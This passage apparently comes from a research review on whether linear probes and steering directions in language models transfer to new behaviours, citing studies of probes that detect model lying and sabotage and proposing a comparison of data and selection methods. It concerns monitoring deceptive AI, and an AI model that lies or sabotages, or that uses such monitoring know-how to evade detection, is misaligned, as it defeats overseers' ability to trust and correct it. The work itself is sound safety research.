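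Two studies compared directions derived from the same training data, and neither found that directions that steer better consistently transfer better. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on a 13B model, the mean-difference direction steered far better than the logistic regression direction but transferred about equally well. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, ranking directions by how well they steered predicted which would transfer better less often than it got the order wrong.

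Marks and Tegmark also changed the data while keeping the fitting method the same. When they added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements, probes became more accurate on translations, which were in neither training set. But the mean difference's steering effect fell from 0.75 to 0.40 in the 13B model, and hardly changed in the 70B model. The 13B result separates the explanations most clearly, because transfer improved while causal effect declined. Results from Jayabahu's mixed probes support the same conclusion, although those probes were trained on more examples and on the behavior used for testing.

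More varied training data doesn't always improve transfer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) varied the number of scenario families in the training data from 1 to 28 while keeping the number of examples fixed. Across 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, adding families did little to improve detection of sabotage in a separate collection of scenarios, while adding examples helped every type of probe. *Did you lie?* (2026) replaced a lie detector's training data with a more varied set and tested it on 31 models. Median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 0.84 with the original data and 0.81 with the varied data.

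New examples may help when they separate the behavior from a cue the probe would otherwise use, which would reconcile these results. "Smaller than" statements are no more varied in topic than "larger than" statements, but they reverse the relation between the order of the numbers and the truth. Conversations with rivals likewise reverse the relation between the expected answer and the truth. Another 20 scenarios may not help if the same cue accompanies lying in all of them, or if the first few scenarios already separated the cue from lying.

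Other work on deception also suggests that probe performance depends on the content of the training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that the types of lie used for training substantially change what probes detect, while more complex probes help only in some cases. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt used to produce the training examples affected performance more than the layer, the choice of tokens or the dataset. Different prompts worked best for different kinds of deception, so it is hard to choose one for a new kind.

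Even with varied training data, a causal test could still help if its inputs also separate the behavior from such cues. Steering with Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction on negated statements would be a more demanding test, because truth and likelihood often conflict there. A study could separate the two explanations by fitting many directions on narrow data and many on varied data, then choosing the most accurate direction and the one with the largest steering effect from each group. It would then score all four choices on behaviors not used for fitting or selection. None of these transfer studies tested all four combinations of training data and selection method.
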